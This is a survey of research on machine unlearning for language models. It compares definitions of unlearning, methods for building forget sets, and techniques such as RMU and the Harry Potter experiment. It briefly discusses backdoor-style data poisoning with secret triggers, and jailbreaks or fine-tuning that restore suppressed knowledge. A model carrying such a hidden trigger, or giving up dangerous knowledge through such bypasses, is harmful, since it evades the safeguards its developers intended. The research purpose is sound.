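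Yao and colleagues argue for unlearning because it is cheaper than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to align a model with human values. RLHF, they say, requires people to write good answers, whereas undesired examples are cheaper to collect because users report them and red-teaming can be largely automatic. They argue that a developer with little money should therefore stop the bad outputs first, since one harmful answer among hundreds can lose a user's trust. Their method took 2% of RLHF's computing time.

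They describe the technical question behind all their tasks as how to remove the impact of training samples quickly. Yet their forget set need not contain any training samples, and they say they are not trying to match a retrained model. They therefore use "unlearning" for two different goals in the same paper.

Liu and colleagues distinguish removing the influence of data from removing a capability. The first matters most for intellectual property, where the complaint is about what the developer trained on. The second is more useful for safety, where the complaint is about what the model can do, wherever it learned it. But they consider the two goals intertwined and include both in their definition of unlearning for language models, while critics would rather keep them separate.

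### Reserving the word for deletion

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, judged against the retraining reference. Approximate unlearning only has to come close to that reference, and one common definition makes "close" precise. Let Θ′ be the unlearned model and Θ_R the retrained one. The definition sets two small numbers, ε and δ, and requires for every set *S* of possible models that

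Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

and that the same holds with Θ′ and Θ_R swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, and that 20% of retraining runs give a model that can recite a certain page. Unlearning must then give such a model between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures of distance, including ones that compare outputs instead of weights, as long as the baseline is retraining.

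A request to "forget harmful behaviour" doesn't specify such a baseline. Someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also the relevant chemistry. A request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. "Forget Stephen King", the kind of request used in RWKU, could cover his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations.

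The main objection is that a rule about what a model may say, however precise, is a policy, and a model can comply with a policy whether or not its training data still influences it. Yoon and colleagues consider such work valuable but want other names for it, and they sort it into five categories by its main aim.

| Category | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The probability of selected outputs | Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation |
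| Obfuscation | Internal representations or confidence, so that answers about the target become unreliable | Distorting hidden states, training the model to spread its probability over many answers |
| Knowledge editing | What the model asserts about a fact or entity | Weight edits, fine-tuning on replacement answers |
| Refusal | Whether the model answers | Training it to say "I don't know" |
| Inference-time intervention | The deployed system, with the weights unchanged | Filters, added instructions, limits on which tokens the model can choose |

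Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can overlap. Li and colleagues, for example, edited facts into refusals, which counts as both editing and refusal.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, also classify methods by intention, but with only two categories, removal and suppression. They put gradient ascent under removal, while Yoon and colleagues put it under suppression. Both choices are understandable, because Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model forget passages of its training text, while Yao and colleagues used the same basic update to stop harmful answers. Ren and colleagues also discuss findings that many methods intended for removal behave like suppression, so what researchers intended a method to do may differ from what it does.

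The terminology also affects how researchers judge success. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) states the goal of unlearning as removing harmful or sensitive knowledge, but formally defines the forget set as a subset of the training data. A reader could expect either a model that lacks the knowledge or one that resembles a model retrained without those records. Yoon and colleagues object to papers that promise deletion and then report only how rarely the model gives the original answers. A model that refuses every question about the forget set scores very well on such a test, even if a retrained model would answer some of them correctly.

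### Derived capabilities

A model can also learn things from training data that no question about the forget set would reveal. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that plausibly comes from training on the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it, such as a reasoning skill, a writing style or a habit of using certain tools.

Their main example is a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical reasoning traces, the worked solutions that another company's model wrote. The new model gets better at mathematics, and the company later demands that the developer make it unlearn the traces. It would not be enough for the model to refuse the questions in the traces, because it would keep the skill it gained from them.

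Suppose the model solves 70% of new mathematics problems, and a model retrained without the traces would solve 55%. Successful unlearning should match the retrained model, so the score should fall to about 55%. If it stayed at 70%, the traces would still have an influence, while if it fell to 40%, the method would also have destroyed ability gained from legitimate data. If the retrained model also solved 70%, the unlearned model should too.

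This standard can require a developer to make a product worse. A method that keeps the mathematical skill while hiding the traces might be commercially attractive, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning if the skill came from the traces.

Data poisoning is another example, in which an attacker plants samples that make a model misbehave, perhaps only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. If the developer identifies all the samples, they form an exact forget set, and removing their influence should remove the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to do this.

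The poisoning case also shows that a behaviour can be a legitimate target of unlearning in their sense if a specified set of training data caused it. They exclude behaviours that someone picks out only as undesirable, without identifying a dataset that caused them.

### Concepts without clear boundaries

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal, which means taking data out of the dataset before training, applies only to discrete pieces of data, such as a scientific paper on designing viruses. Knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule isn't discrete, because a model can learn it as a pattern across many documents. A high school chemistry curriculum is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and removing all of that chemistry would be excessive.

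In their Spider-Man example, a forget set that misses the photographs of Halloween costumes is too narrow. A forget set could also be too broad if it contained everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. Retraining without all of this might stop the model from drawing Spider-Man, but it would also remove a lot of knowledge that nobody asked to remove.

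The image generator CommonCanvas can similarly produce images that resemble Mickey Mouse, even though its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. The dataset contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey, but it did contain people's own photographs, such as ones from Disney World.

Besides the gap between removing data and suppressing outputs, which runs in both directions, Bogen and colleagues identify three other mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it can do:

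- A model is not the same as its outputs. If a user's prompt includes someone's address and demographic details, a model trained without that person's records may still infer their health status from data about similar people.
- Outputs are not the same as their uses. A harmless detail about one chemical reaction could be the missing piece for someone who already knows the rest of a dangerous recipe.
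- Unlearning can have unintended consequences, such as changed answers to seemingly unrelated questions.

Suppression may also require the overall system to retain the information that the developer wanted to remove from the model, since a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him. Bogen and colleagues think suppression methods resemble alignment more than unlearning. But they also suspect that many people asking for unlearning really care about suppression, and suggest that research meant to influence policy should perhaps focus on it.

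The Spider-Man argument is strong against anyone who promises to remove a concept by deleting records, but weaker against methods that change the weights directly, since these don't need a complete list of the documents the model learned the concept from. Bogen and colleagues classify most such methods as suppression because they don't guarantee a result that resembles retraining. This is partly a matter of definition, since a method could make knowledge unrecoverable by every known test and still count as suppression in their terms.

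### Objections to the retraining standard

The most practical objection Yoon and colleagues address is that nobody can retrain a frontier model for each request, and many developers lack the original data or a record of where it came from. They reply that difficulty doesn't change the goal. A developer can compare the unlearned model with a stated substitute, such as a checkpoint saved before the model saw the forget set, or a smaller model retrained without it. A developer without a good substitute can instead claim, for example, that the model no longer discloses the information.

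A model retrained without the deleted records may also not behave as anyone wants. It might invent an answer, or it might still answer correctly because the same information appears elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues accept both as correct outcomes of deletion. A company that wants the model to stay silent even about information its remaining data legitimately contains is asking for a policy on what the model may say, rather than for deletion.

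Yoon and colleagues accept that keeping the model from answering is often enough when the only risk is that users will see the information. This is a large concession, because many developers who want to stop abusive or dangerous answers are mainly worried about what users see. But Yoon and colleagues hold that it isn't enough when the request is to remove the data's influence, or when the forgetting has to survive further processing of the model.

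### Untraining and unlearning

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) also proposes two terms, but it assigns "unlearning" the opposite way. It defines training as reducing a model's error on a finite set of examples, and learning as generalising to the distribution those examples came from. It would therefore call reversing the effect of particular examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

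This gives some behaviours a retraining reference after all. Let *B* be all the training examples that show the behaviour, and let the forget set *F* be a representative part of *B*. Untraining should produce a model like *A*(*D* \ *F*), while unlearning should produce one like *A*(*D* \ *B*). If *F* contains all of *B*, these target models are the same.

They explain the difference with a memorisation score, which is the probability that a model predicts an example correctly if it trained on that example, minus the probability if it didn't. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" might score 0.95, because a model would give that label only if it had trained on the photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat, correctly labelled, might score 0.01, because a model can learn the same thing from thousands of others. Untraining the ordinary photograph therefore requires almost no change to the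 model, while unlearning cats, with that photograph as an example, requires a large change.

The distinction matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which deletion algorithms failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the corrupted samples. They also argue that the two goals need different tests. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular example was in the training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is evidence of untraining, but the model may still retain everything the examples were supposed to represent.

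Their definition weakens the claim that behaviours have no retraining reference, but it doesn't solve the Spider-Man problem, because someone still has to decide what belongs in *B*. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that specifying this may be impossible in practice. They also exclude general capabilities that arise from many kinds of data, such as an image model's ability to detect edges. Compliance with harmful requests may well be one of these, since a model could acquire it from ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions.

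### Words and guarantees

A simpler proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each term comes with an explicit guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues object to the similar terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" because they could describe either an algorithm's input or its effect on the model. An algorithm given 50 records might change nothing, remove only the influence of those records, or remove an entire concept.

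Suppose a training set contains 1,000 abusive passages and a developer has found 50 of them. After the developer applies some method, the model could be as abusive as before, or it could refuse every prompt that used to produce abuse. Whether either result counts as unlearning depends on how the term is defined.

| Standard | Model as abusive as before | Model that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Match a model retrained without the 50 passages | Probably passes, since 950 remain | Fails, since retraining would not teach it to refuse |
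| Match a model retrained without all 1,000 | Fails, if the retrained model is civil | Fails, if the retrained model would answer civilly |
| Obey a policy against abuse | Fails | Passes |

Each standard leads to a different pair of verdicts, so the dispute isn't only about words. A company that has to honour a deletion request and a company that wants a civil chatbot need different guarantees, and evidence for one guarantee may count against the other. Which company's goal is called "unlearning" matters much less. Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues make opposite choices, but both groups want researchers to state which problem they are solving.

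New labels won't make every study easy to classify. Liu and colleagues say Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment targeted content about the series from any source, which would make it unlearning as Triantafillou and colleagues define it. But Triantafillou and colleagues list the experiment as untraining, and Yoon and colleagues list it as knowledge editing. Xu and colleagues instead use separate terms for deleting a source record, suppressing a behaviour, replacing an association and changing parameters to remove a target. They add that changing the parameters doesn't by itself show that the target is gone.

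None of the three standards in the table provides the guarantee that the scoping argument requires. Someone who wants to remove virology from a model doesn't care which documents it came from, so the goal isn't to match a model retrained without a particular dataset. A policy on outputs is too weak because jailbreaks or fine-tuning might defeat it. A suitable guarantee might be that restoring the knowledge would take about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, which, as Bogen and colleagues note, can't enforce system-level filters on their own. Yoon and colleagues would still call the target policy-defined, since people choose what counts as dangerous virology. But a model that refused every dangerous question would still fail to meet this guarantee if an hour of fine-tuning restored the answers.

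## What counts as a forget set

An unlearning method works only from the forget set, whatever guarantee the developer wants. Unless the target is a list of training records, the developer relies on the change spreading from the examples in the set to everything else the model should forget. Most studies of unlearning take the forget set as given. Several from 2025 and 2026 examine where it should come from, and they show that a poor choice of examples can fail to remove the target or damage the rest of the model.

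### How far a change spreads

Gradient ascent on a forget set also changes the loss on texts outside it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, estimate this effect from gradients. If *g*_F is the average gradient of the loss on the forget set and *g*_T is the average gradient on some other set of texts *T*, then one step with learning rate η changes the loss on *T* by about

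η × (g_F · g_T)

The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It is large when the two gradients point in similar directions and near zero when they are unrelated. Suppose a model has two weights, and the sentence "Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione" has the gradient (1, 0). If a paraphrase has the gradient (0.9, 0.1), its loss rises 0.9 times as fast as the original's. If a sentence about Harry's owl has the gradient (0.1, 0.9), its loss rises only 0.1 times as fast, although both sentences are about Harry Potter.

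The estimate holds only for a single small step, but it explains why the effects of unlearning a forget set may not match the scope the developer intended.

### Five sources of examples

Developers get forget sets from five main sources, and each rests on its own assumption.

| Source | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The files of the novels in the pretraining data | The developer can find all the relevant records, and they contain little that the model should keep |
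| Undesired examples | Abusive replies that users reported | The cases nobody reported resemble the reported ones |
| A corpus on the subject | Virology papers | The papers cover what the model knows, wherever it learned it |
| Text written by another model | A textbook by GPT-4o-mini | The writer knows roughly what the target model knows |
| Text drawn from the target model | Its own answers about Harry Potter | The right prompts bring out everything it knows |

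A developer can also use undesired examples to look for relevant training records. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted output and searches a mixed corpus for matching training data. It averages the gradients of these seed examples and collects the samples whose gradients are closest to that average in direction. From this pool it picks a small group whose gradients add up to roughly the seeds' average, which avoids filling the forget set with near-duplicates.

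In one test, 100 Harry Potter passages were hidden among about 15,000 general instructions, and in another, 200 biosecurity questions were hidden among 20,000 medical ones. In most settings across four unlearning methods and two model families, choosing the forget and retain sets by gradient similarity preserved more general performance than earlier ways of selecting data, for about the same amount of forgetting. The approach needs a corpus that contains the relevant material, and a similar gradient doesn't prove that a sample caused the behaviour.

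People can assemble a corpus on the subject without access to the training data, but the work can be expensive. For WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, experts defined the threats, chose the subfields and filtered the papers. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say such work may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This expense is the main reason to have a model write the examples.

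### Domain-level and instance-level forgetting

A developer has to define what a forget set should represent before judging whether it is a good sample. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions, one for a whole subject and one for a single statement.

At the domain level, a function φ assigns each text to a subject. If *q* is the target subject, such as Harry Potter, and *D* is the training set, the real forget set contains every training text that φ assigns to *q*:

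F_real = {x ∈ D : φ(x) = q}

The ideal forget set adds every text outside the training data that carries the same information as one of these texts:

F_ideal = F_real ∪ {x′ ∉ D : x′ ~ x for some x in F_real}

The symbol ~ means "semantically equivalent", which for Xu and colleagues covers paraphrases and logical entailments. At the instance level, *q* is a statement such as "Ron is 16 years old". The real forget set, {x ∈ D : x = q}, contains the copies of that exact statement in the training data. The ideal set again adds the equivalent variants.

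Nobody can write out an ideal forget set, because a sentence has no fixed number of paraphrases, so developers can only approximate it with a synthetic set. The domain-level definition also assumes φ is given, which leaves open how to decide which texts belong to the subject.

The instance-level definition also has a gap. Taken literally, it leaves out paraphrases that are in the training data, since they are neither identical to *q* nor outside *D*. Xu and colleagues clearly mean to include such paraphrases, but they still treat retraining without the real forget set as the most feasible reference, and that would leave the paraphrases in the training data.

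The ideal set includes statements that the target fact entails, but not the facts from which a user could deduce it. If the target is "Ron's sister is Ginny", the set includes "Ron has a sister" but leaves out the facts about Arthur Weasley's children. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) adds such supporting facts to the forget set. It chooses them with a minimum cut, which is the smallest set whose removal breaks every path to the target in a network of facts.

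To check that the benefit didn't come from having more examples, the researchers compared two kinds of forget set with 236 examples each on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. With all five unlearning methods, the model forgot more when the set included supporting facts than when it only restated the targets, but the score for nearby knowledge also fell. In the best case, the forgetting score rose from 0.716 to 0.883, while the score for nearby knowledge fell from 0.924 to 0.891.

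### Synthetic textbooks

Zhu and colleagues need only the name of a subject to produce a forget set. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini lists 10 subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which makes 800.
3. For each bullet point, it writes five textbook-style chapters, 4,000 in all.
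4. The researchers split the chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

They tested the result on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, which gives six combinations per subject. Their score is half the percentage drop in accuracy on the target, plus half the average percentage change on general tests. For example, with the expert-made set and RMU, Mistral's accuracy on biosecurity questions fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54.2%. General performance fell by 5.2%, so the score is 27.1 − 2.6 = 24.5.

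The table gives the mean of the six scores for each forget set. The filtered set contains passages that GPT-4o-mini picked from existing web datasets, and the keyword set contains facts it listed when given only the subject's name. The "expert" set for Harry Potter is text from the novels.

| Subject | Expert-made | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 22.4 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
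| Cybersecurity | 15.0 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Harry Potter | 15.9 | 28.1 | – | – |

Zhu and colleagues call their textbooks comparable to expert-made sets. This is generous for biosecurity, where the expert set scored higher in five of the six combinations. In cybersecurity the expert set scored higher in four of six, but one combination, in which the model almost lost the ability to do arithmetic, lowered its average. The textbook scored higher in all six Harry Potter comparisons.

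A textbook about the Harry Potter novels worked better as a forget set than the novels themselves on a test of multiple-choice questions about the story, because explanatory prose states the answers more directly than a novel does. But text from the novels reduced verbatim recitation at least as much as the textbook did with all five methods Xu and colleagues tried. The better forget set therefore depends on whether the target is knowledge of the story or the behaviour of reciting it.

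The pipeline's intermediate steps are meant to vary the text. Asking directly for chapters produced more repetitive text and lowered the average score from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter and from 17.8 to 14.2 for biosecurity. It made little difference for cybersecurity, so variety seems to help in some subjects but not all.

### Text drawn from the target model

A textbook written by another model may include things the target model never learned and omit things it did learn. Zhu and colleagues also had Mistral and Llama 3 write their own textbooks. Mistral's worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama 3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbook than with GPT-4o-mini's.

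Xu and colleagues' method, BiForget, has the target model generate all the examples. For a whole subject, it prompts the model to list relevant points, such as characters, and then to write questions, answers and explanations about each one. It stops when new samples add almost nothing to the variety of the set. A second stage looks for knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It uses jailbreak prompts and also generates question-answer pairs, keeping those to which the model gives an unusually high probability, a sign of memorisation. For a single statement, BiForget only has the model rephrase it.

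Generating the Harry Potter forget set took about five hours on one GPU. The set was half the size of the novels' text and a fifth the size of the textbook. Models unlearned using gradient ascent with a retain term scored 20.7 on the material they should keep when the forget set was the generated one, 12.0 when it was the novels' text, and 9.2 when it was the textbook. A retrained model scored 74.5, so even the best of the three forget sets left the model badly damaged.

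On biosecurity, BiForget's set worked better than the expert-made one. With RMU, it cut Llama 3's accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5%, compared with 28.4% for the expert set, and better preserved general knowledge. On cybersecurity, the expert set caused more forgetting with all three methods. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which made the examples it wrote worse. Its accuracy on the subject was only 47.2% before unlearning.

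In a test of BiForget on single statements, using the smallest TOFU split (questions about two invented authors), adding paraphrases raised forget quality for all five methods. Gradient ascent rose from 0.01 to 0.14, past the 0.05 threshold, and a method called OBLIVIATE rose from 0.08 to 0.92. General performance fell by 0.02 at most. Some of the apparent weakness of unlearning methods on this dataset, whose questions follow fixed templates, therefore came from the narrow wording of the forget set.

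The same textbook-style data can also give different results in different studies. Used with ELM, another unlearning method, it reduced Llama 3's biosecurity accuracy to 45% in Zhu and colleagues' tests but only to 60% in Xu and colleagues'. Zhu and colleagues searched over settings and reported the best three for each forget set, so tuning may explain part of the difference.

### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

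Someone who asks a company to remove their personal details can list the details but can't see which ones the model has learned. The resulting forget set may therefore omit things the model knows, which Kim and colleagues call "under unlearning", or include things it never learned, which they call "out-of-knowledge unlearning".

They tested both on Llama 2 7B with 20 invented authors from TOFU. They taught the model ten facts about each author as question-answer pairs and withheld five others. The first forget set contained five of the ten known facts about each author. The second added the five withheld facts. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

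| Questions | Before unlearning | Forget set of known facts | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts about the same authors, left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the first set, the omitted facts about the target authors became only slightly less likely than facts about unrelated authors. The model was getting worse in general, and forgetting hardly spread from one fact about a person to the rest. This suggests that listing a few facts about a person may not be enough to remove them from a model.

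The never-learned facts barely increased forgetting of the known ones, but they did much more damage to everything else. One reason is that answers the model doesn't know produce large gradients from the start, even though there is no stored fact to remove. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's raw score, before conversion to a probability, has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. It is 0.005 for a token at 99.5% and 0.99 for one at 1%. Kim and colleagues found that the gradients of never-learned facts overlapped with those of the retained facts much more than the gradients of known facts did.

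Their remedy, CONFS, also draws the forget set from the target model. They prompt the model with a person's name five times, and GPT-4o breaks the answers into triples. They then prompt the model for further details, such as the publication year of a book it has named. Each triple becomes a question, which they put to the model five more times and drop if the answers contradict the original too strongly.

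CONFS does not distinguish a learned fact from a falsehood the model repeats consistently. In the TOFU test, 54% of its facts were not among those the researchers had taught the model, compared with 68% for the RWKU procedure and 91% for free recall. Kim and colleagues accept stable falsehoods because a user would still see them. Loss on retained facts rose by 0.11 with CONFS, 0.31 with the RWKU procedure and 3.53 with free recall.

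With gradient ascent, the CONFS set lowered the probability of the target answers from 0.99 to 0.37 and left that of the retained answers at 0.62. The benchmark's own forget set lowered the probability of the target answers further, to 0.30, but also did more damage to the retained answers, leaving them at 0.33. CONFS handles only facts that fit into triples, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that long narratives and procedures would need a different approach.

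### Requests that name a song or a book

A rights holder who asks a developer to stop a model from reproducing a song is unlikely to know which documents the model learned the lyrics from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set, a step it calls curation. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, contains 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts.

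The words of a well-known work can appear in many different documents. Jha and colleagues found lyrics from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Their sources for the song include a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a corpus collected before the song's release, because it quotes a poem from 1910. Jha and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can complete a text word for word even after its developers have removed every exact match from the training data.

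CleanSlate measures recitation much as Cooper and colleagues did, with the same threshold for counting a window of text as extractable, but it uses 200-character windows. Each unlearning request names 50 works. Unlearning succeeds if windows from those works become unextractable, other works are unaffected and the model retains factual knowledge. After unlearning *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, for example, the model should retain the fact that the Dursleys make Harry sleep in the cupboard under the stairs.

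The researchers built some forget sets by searching training corpora for passages that resembled the requested works. As a stress test, they built another from the works' own text, using the same windows as the evaluation. The table shows results for one search method and for the works' own text, averaged over three models. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimisation. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted tokens.

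| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable windows, requested works | Fewer extractable windows, other works | Change on general tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| The works' own text | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The works' own text | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
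| The works' own text | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The same search results appear useless as a forget set with SimNPO and nearly perfect with UNDIAL, so a forget set can't be judged apart from the unlearning method. The sets also differed in size, and larger ones led to more training steps, so comparing rows doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of text.

Every combination that stopped a model from reproducing the 50 requested works also stopped it from reproducing most of the others, even when the forget set contained only text from those 50. Jha and colleagues suggest that different works share supporting text in the training data. Another possibility is that 50 examples of recitation lead a model to recite less in general. In that case, the method would have changed a behaviour when the request was only to forget certain works.

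### How many examples are enough

Unlearning may not require finding every relevant document. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) shows that on WMDP and MUSE, a very small part of the forget set is enough, even if researchers pick it at random. Keywords from the forget set account for much of the effect. Bushipaka and colleagues note that a smaller set may need more training steps to reach the same result.

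This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that forgetting doesn't spread between facts about the same author. Both may be right, because a few virology papers share much of their vocabulary with the rest of the field, while an invented author's birthplace shares little with her book titles except her name. But if unlearning depends mainly on keywords, a small forget set might fail on questions that avoid the usual terms, and a benchmark whose questions use those terms would not reveal the failure.

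### How the model learned the target

The same forget set can work well on one piece of knowledge and badly on another, depending on how the model learned each. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing the models one group's biographies ten times as often as the others. They then used a forget set of questions and answers to make the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer.

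In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on these questions to below 20% for both groups. But when the prompt was the beginning of a biography, the model filled in the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequently seen people. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models. A forget set of questions can therefore miss knowledge that appears in another format, especially if the model was trained on it often.

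Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They compared frequent facts, such as the capitals of well-known countries, with rare ones, such as the capitals of obscure countries. The frequent facts appeared at least 100 times as often in the training data. Rare facts were easier to unlearn. Even when the model stopped naming a frequently mentioned capital, it could still mark the right answer as true almost as confidently as before.

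The wording of the training data also affects unlearning. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts, using either one description of each fact or three paraphrases. In 44 of 48 comparisons, unlearning separated target facts from retained ones at least as well in the models trained on paraphrases as in those trained on single descriptions.

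This result may be compatible with the one on frequency, even though three paraphrases also mean more exposure. Wu and colleagues paraphrased every fact, including the ones to keep, and compared two models, while Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts within one model. Learning everything in several wordings may make facts easier to separate, even if a fact that appears more often than its neighbours is harder to remove.

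Wu and colleagues also embedded facts in encyclopedia-style paragraphs about a person. When they tried to remove only some of the facts in a paragraph, the rest mostly disappeared at about the same rate. Results improved when the target was everything about certain people, and therefore whole paragraphs, and when each fact in a paragraph had its own sentence.

Their experiments also compare the original training texts with new paraphrases as forget sets. Several paraphrases worked better than the exact training text in 12 of 16 comparisons when the model had learned the facts from separate sentences, but the original text did better in 7 of 8 when it had learned them from mixed paragraphs. The differences were often small, but they suggest that having the exact training records isn't always an advantage when the target is a fact. All these models learned the facts through fine-tuning, so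 the results may not carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

### Four small forget sets for Harry Potter

The table gives a small forget set for each size of target and examples of what it leaves out.

| Target | Forget set | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | The seven files in the training set that contain the novels | Duplicate copies, reviews with long quotations, plot summaries |
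| One fact | "Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione", with three paraphrases | The reverse question ("Whose best friends are Ron and Hermione?"), scenes that imply the friendship |
| A body of knowledge | Twenty questions with answers, five each on characters, plot, spells and places | Any detail the questions don't touch, prompts that name no character |
| A behaviour | The openings of 20 passages, each with the book's own continuation as the undesired response | Other passages, direct requests such as "recite chapter one" |

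The first set is complete if the request covers only those seven files. If it covers the text of the novels wherever it appears, the developer has to search for copies and quotations, as in CleanSlate. For the single fact, the developer could add more paraphrases to help cover rewordings, as well as the reverse question and some supporting facts. Each addition increases the risk of damaging other knowledge about the three friends.

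Twenty questions are far too few to cover the whole Harry Potter series if forgetting spreads as little as it did between facts about TOFU's fictitious authors. A model that no longer knows where Harry goes to school might still know what Aunt Petunia said about the frying pan. Adding thousands of questions would improve coverage, but some would be about details the model never learned, such as the name of a minor shopkeeper, and including those could do more harm than good.

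The set of passages may have the opposite problem and affect too much. In CleanSlate, models that stopped reciting the requested works usually stopped reciting others as well, so training on these 20 examples could also stop a model from reciting nursery rhymes and the US Constitution. A publisher might not care, and a developer who wants to prevent all long quotations from copyrighted books might welcome the effect on other copyrighted books.

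## Removing a body of knowledge

A forget set can only sample a body of knowledge, so an unlearning method also has to change the model's answers to questions outside the set. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model continue Harry Potter text as if it had never been trained on the books. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, which disrupts a model's internal states when it processes text about the target knowledge. Researchers working on hazardous knowledge still extend RMU or compare new methods with it.

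### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich first considered gradient ascent on the Harry Potter novels and found it unpromising. Suppose the next word after "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is" is "Harry". Predicting it takes only ordinary English, so penalising it would make the model worse at completing "my name is". Lowering the probability of "Ron" as one of Harry's best friends also helps little, because the model will switch to "Hermione".

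They wanted to replace each token in the novels with a generic prediction, the token that a model not trained on the books would predict. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

The first was to train the model further in the wrong direction. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the novels (2.1 million tokens) and on synthetic blog posts, discussions and wiki-style entries about them (another million). The resulting "reinforced" model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt suggests Harry Potter. A token whose score rises during this training is probably specific to the books, so they lowered its score. If *v* is the list of raw scores a model gives to every possible next token, then

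v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that further training raised. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. For example, if further training raises the score of "Ron" from 10 to 11 and leaves "his" at 7, the generic score of "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, and "his" becomes the top prediction. The formula does little when the original model is already almost certain of the answer, because further training can hardly raise the score. The formula alone failed on prompts as basic as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

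The second way was to disguise the text. GPT-4 picked out about 1,500 names and expressions from the books and suggested a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. The original model's predictions on the disguised text became the training targets for the real text. On their own, these targets would teach the model to continue "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is" with "Jon". To avoid such contradictions, the researchers left a name out of the loss after its first appearance in a block of text.

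The final method applied the formula to the predictions on the disguised text and took the top-scoring token as the new label. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the real text with these labels. For example, the label for "wands" in "They directed their wands" was "gaze". The method has no separate retain set, but many words in the novels are ordinary English with unremarkable labels, which probably helped preserve the model's language ability.

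After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 22% to zero. On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General abilities fell slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, dropping from 57.7% to 55.7%.

The researchers found a few leaks. When asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model listed Hogwarts but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series. It also retained the books' insult for people of non-magical parentage. The researchers described their tests as limited and released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

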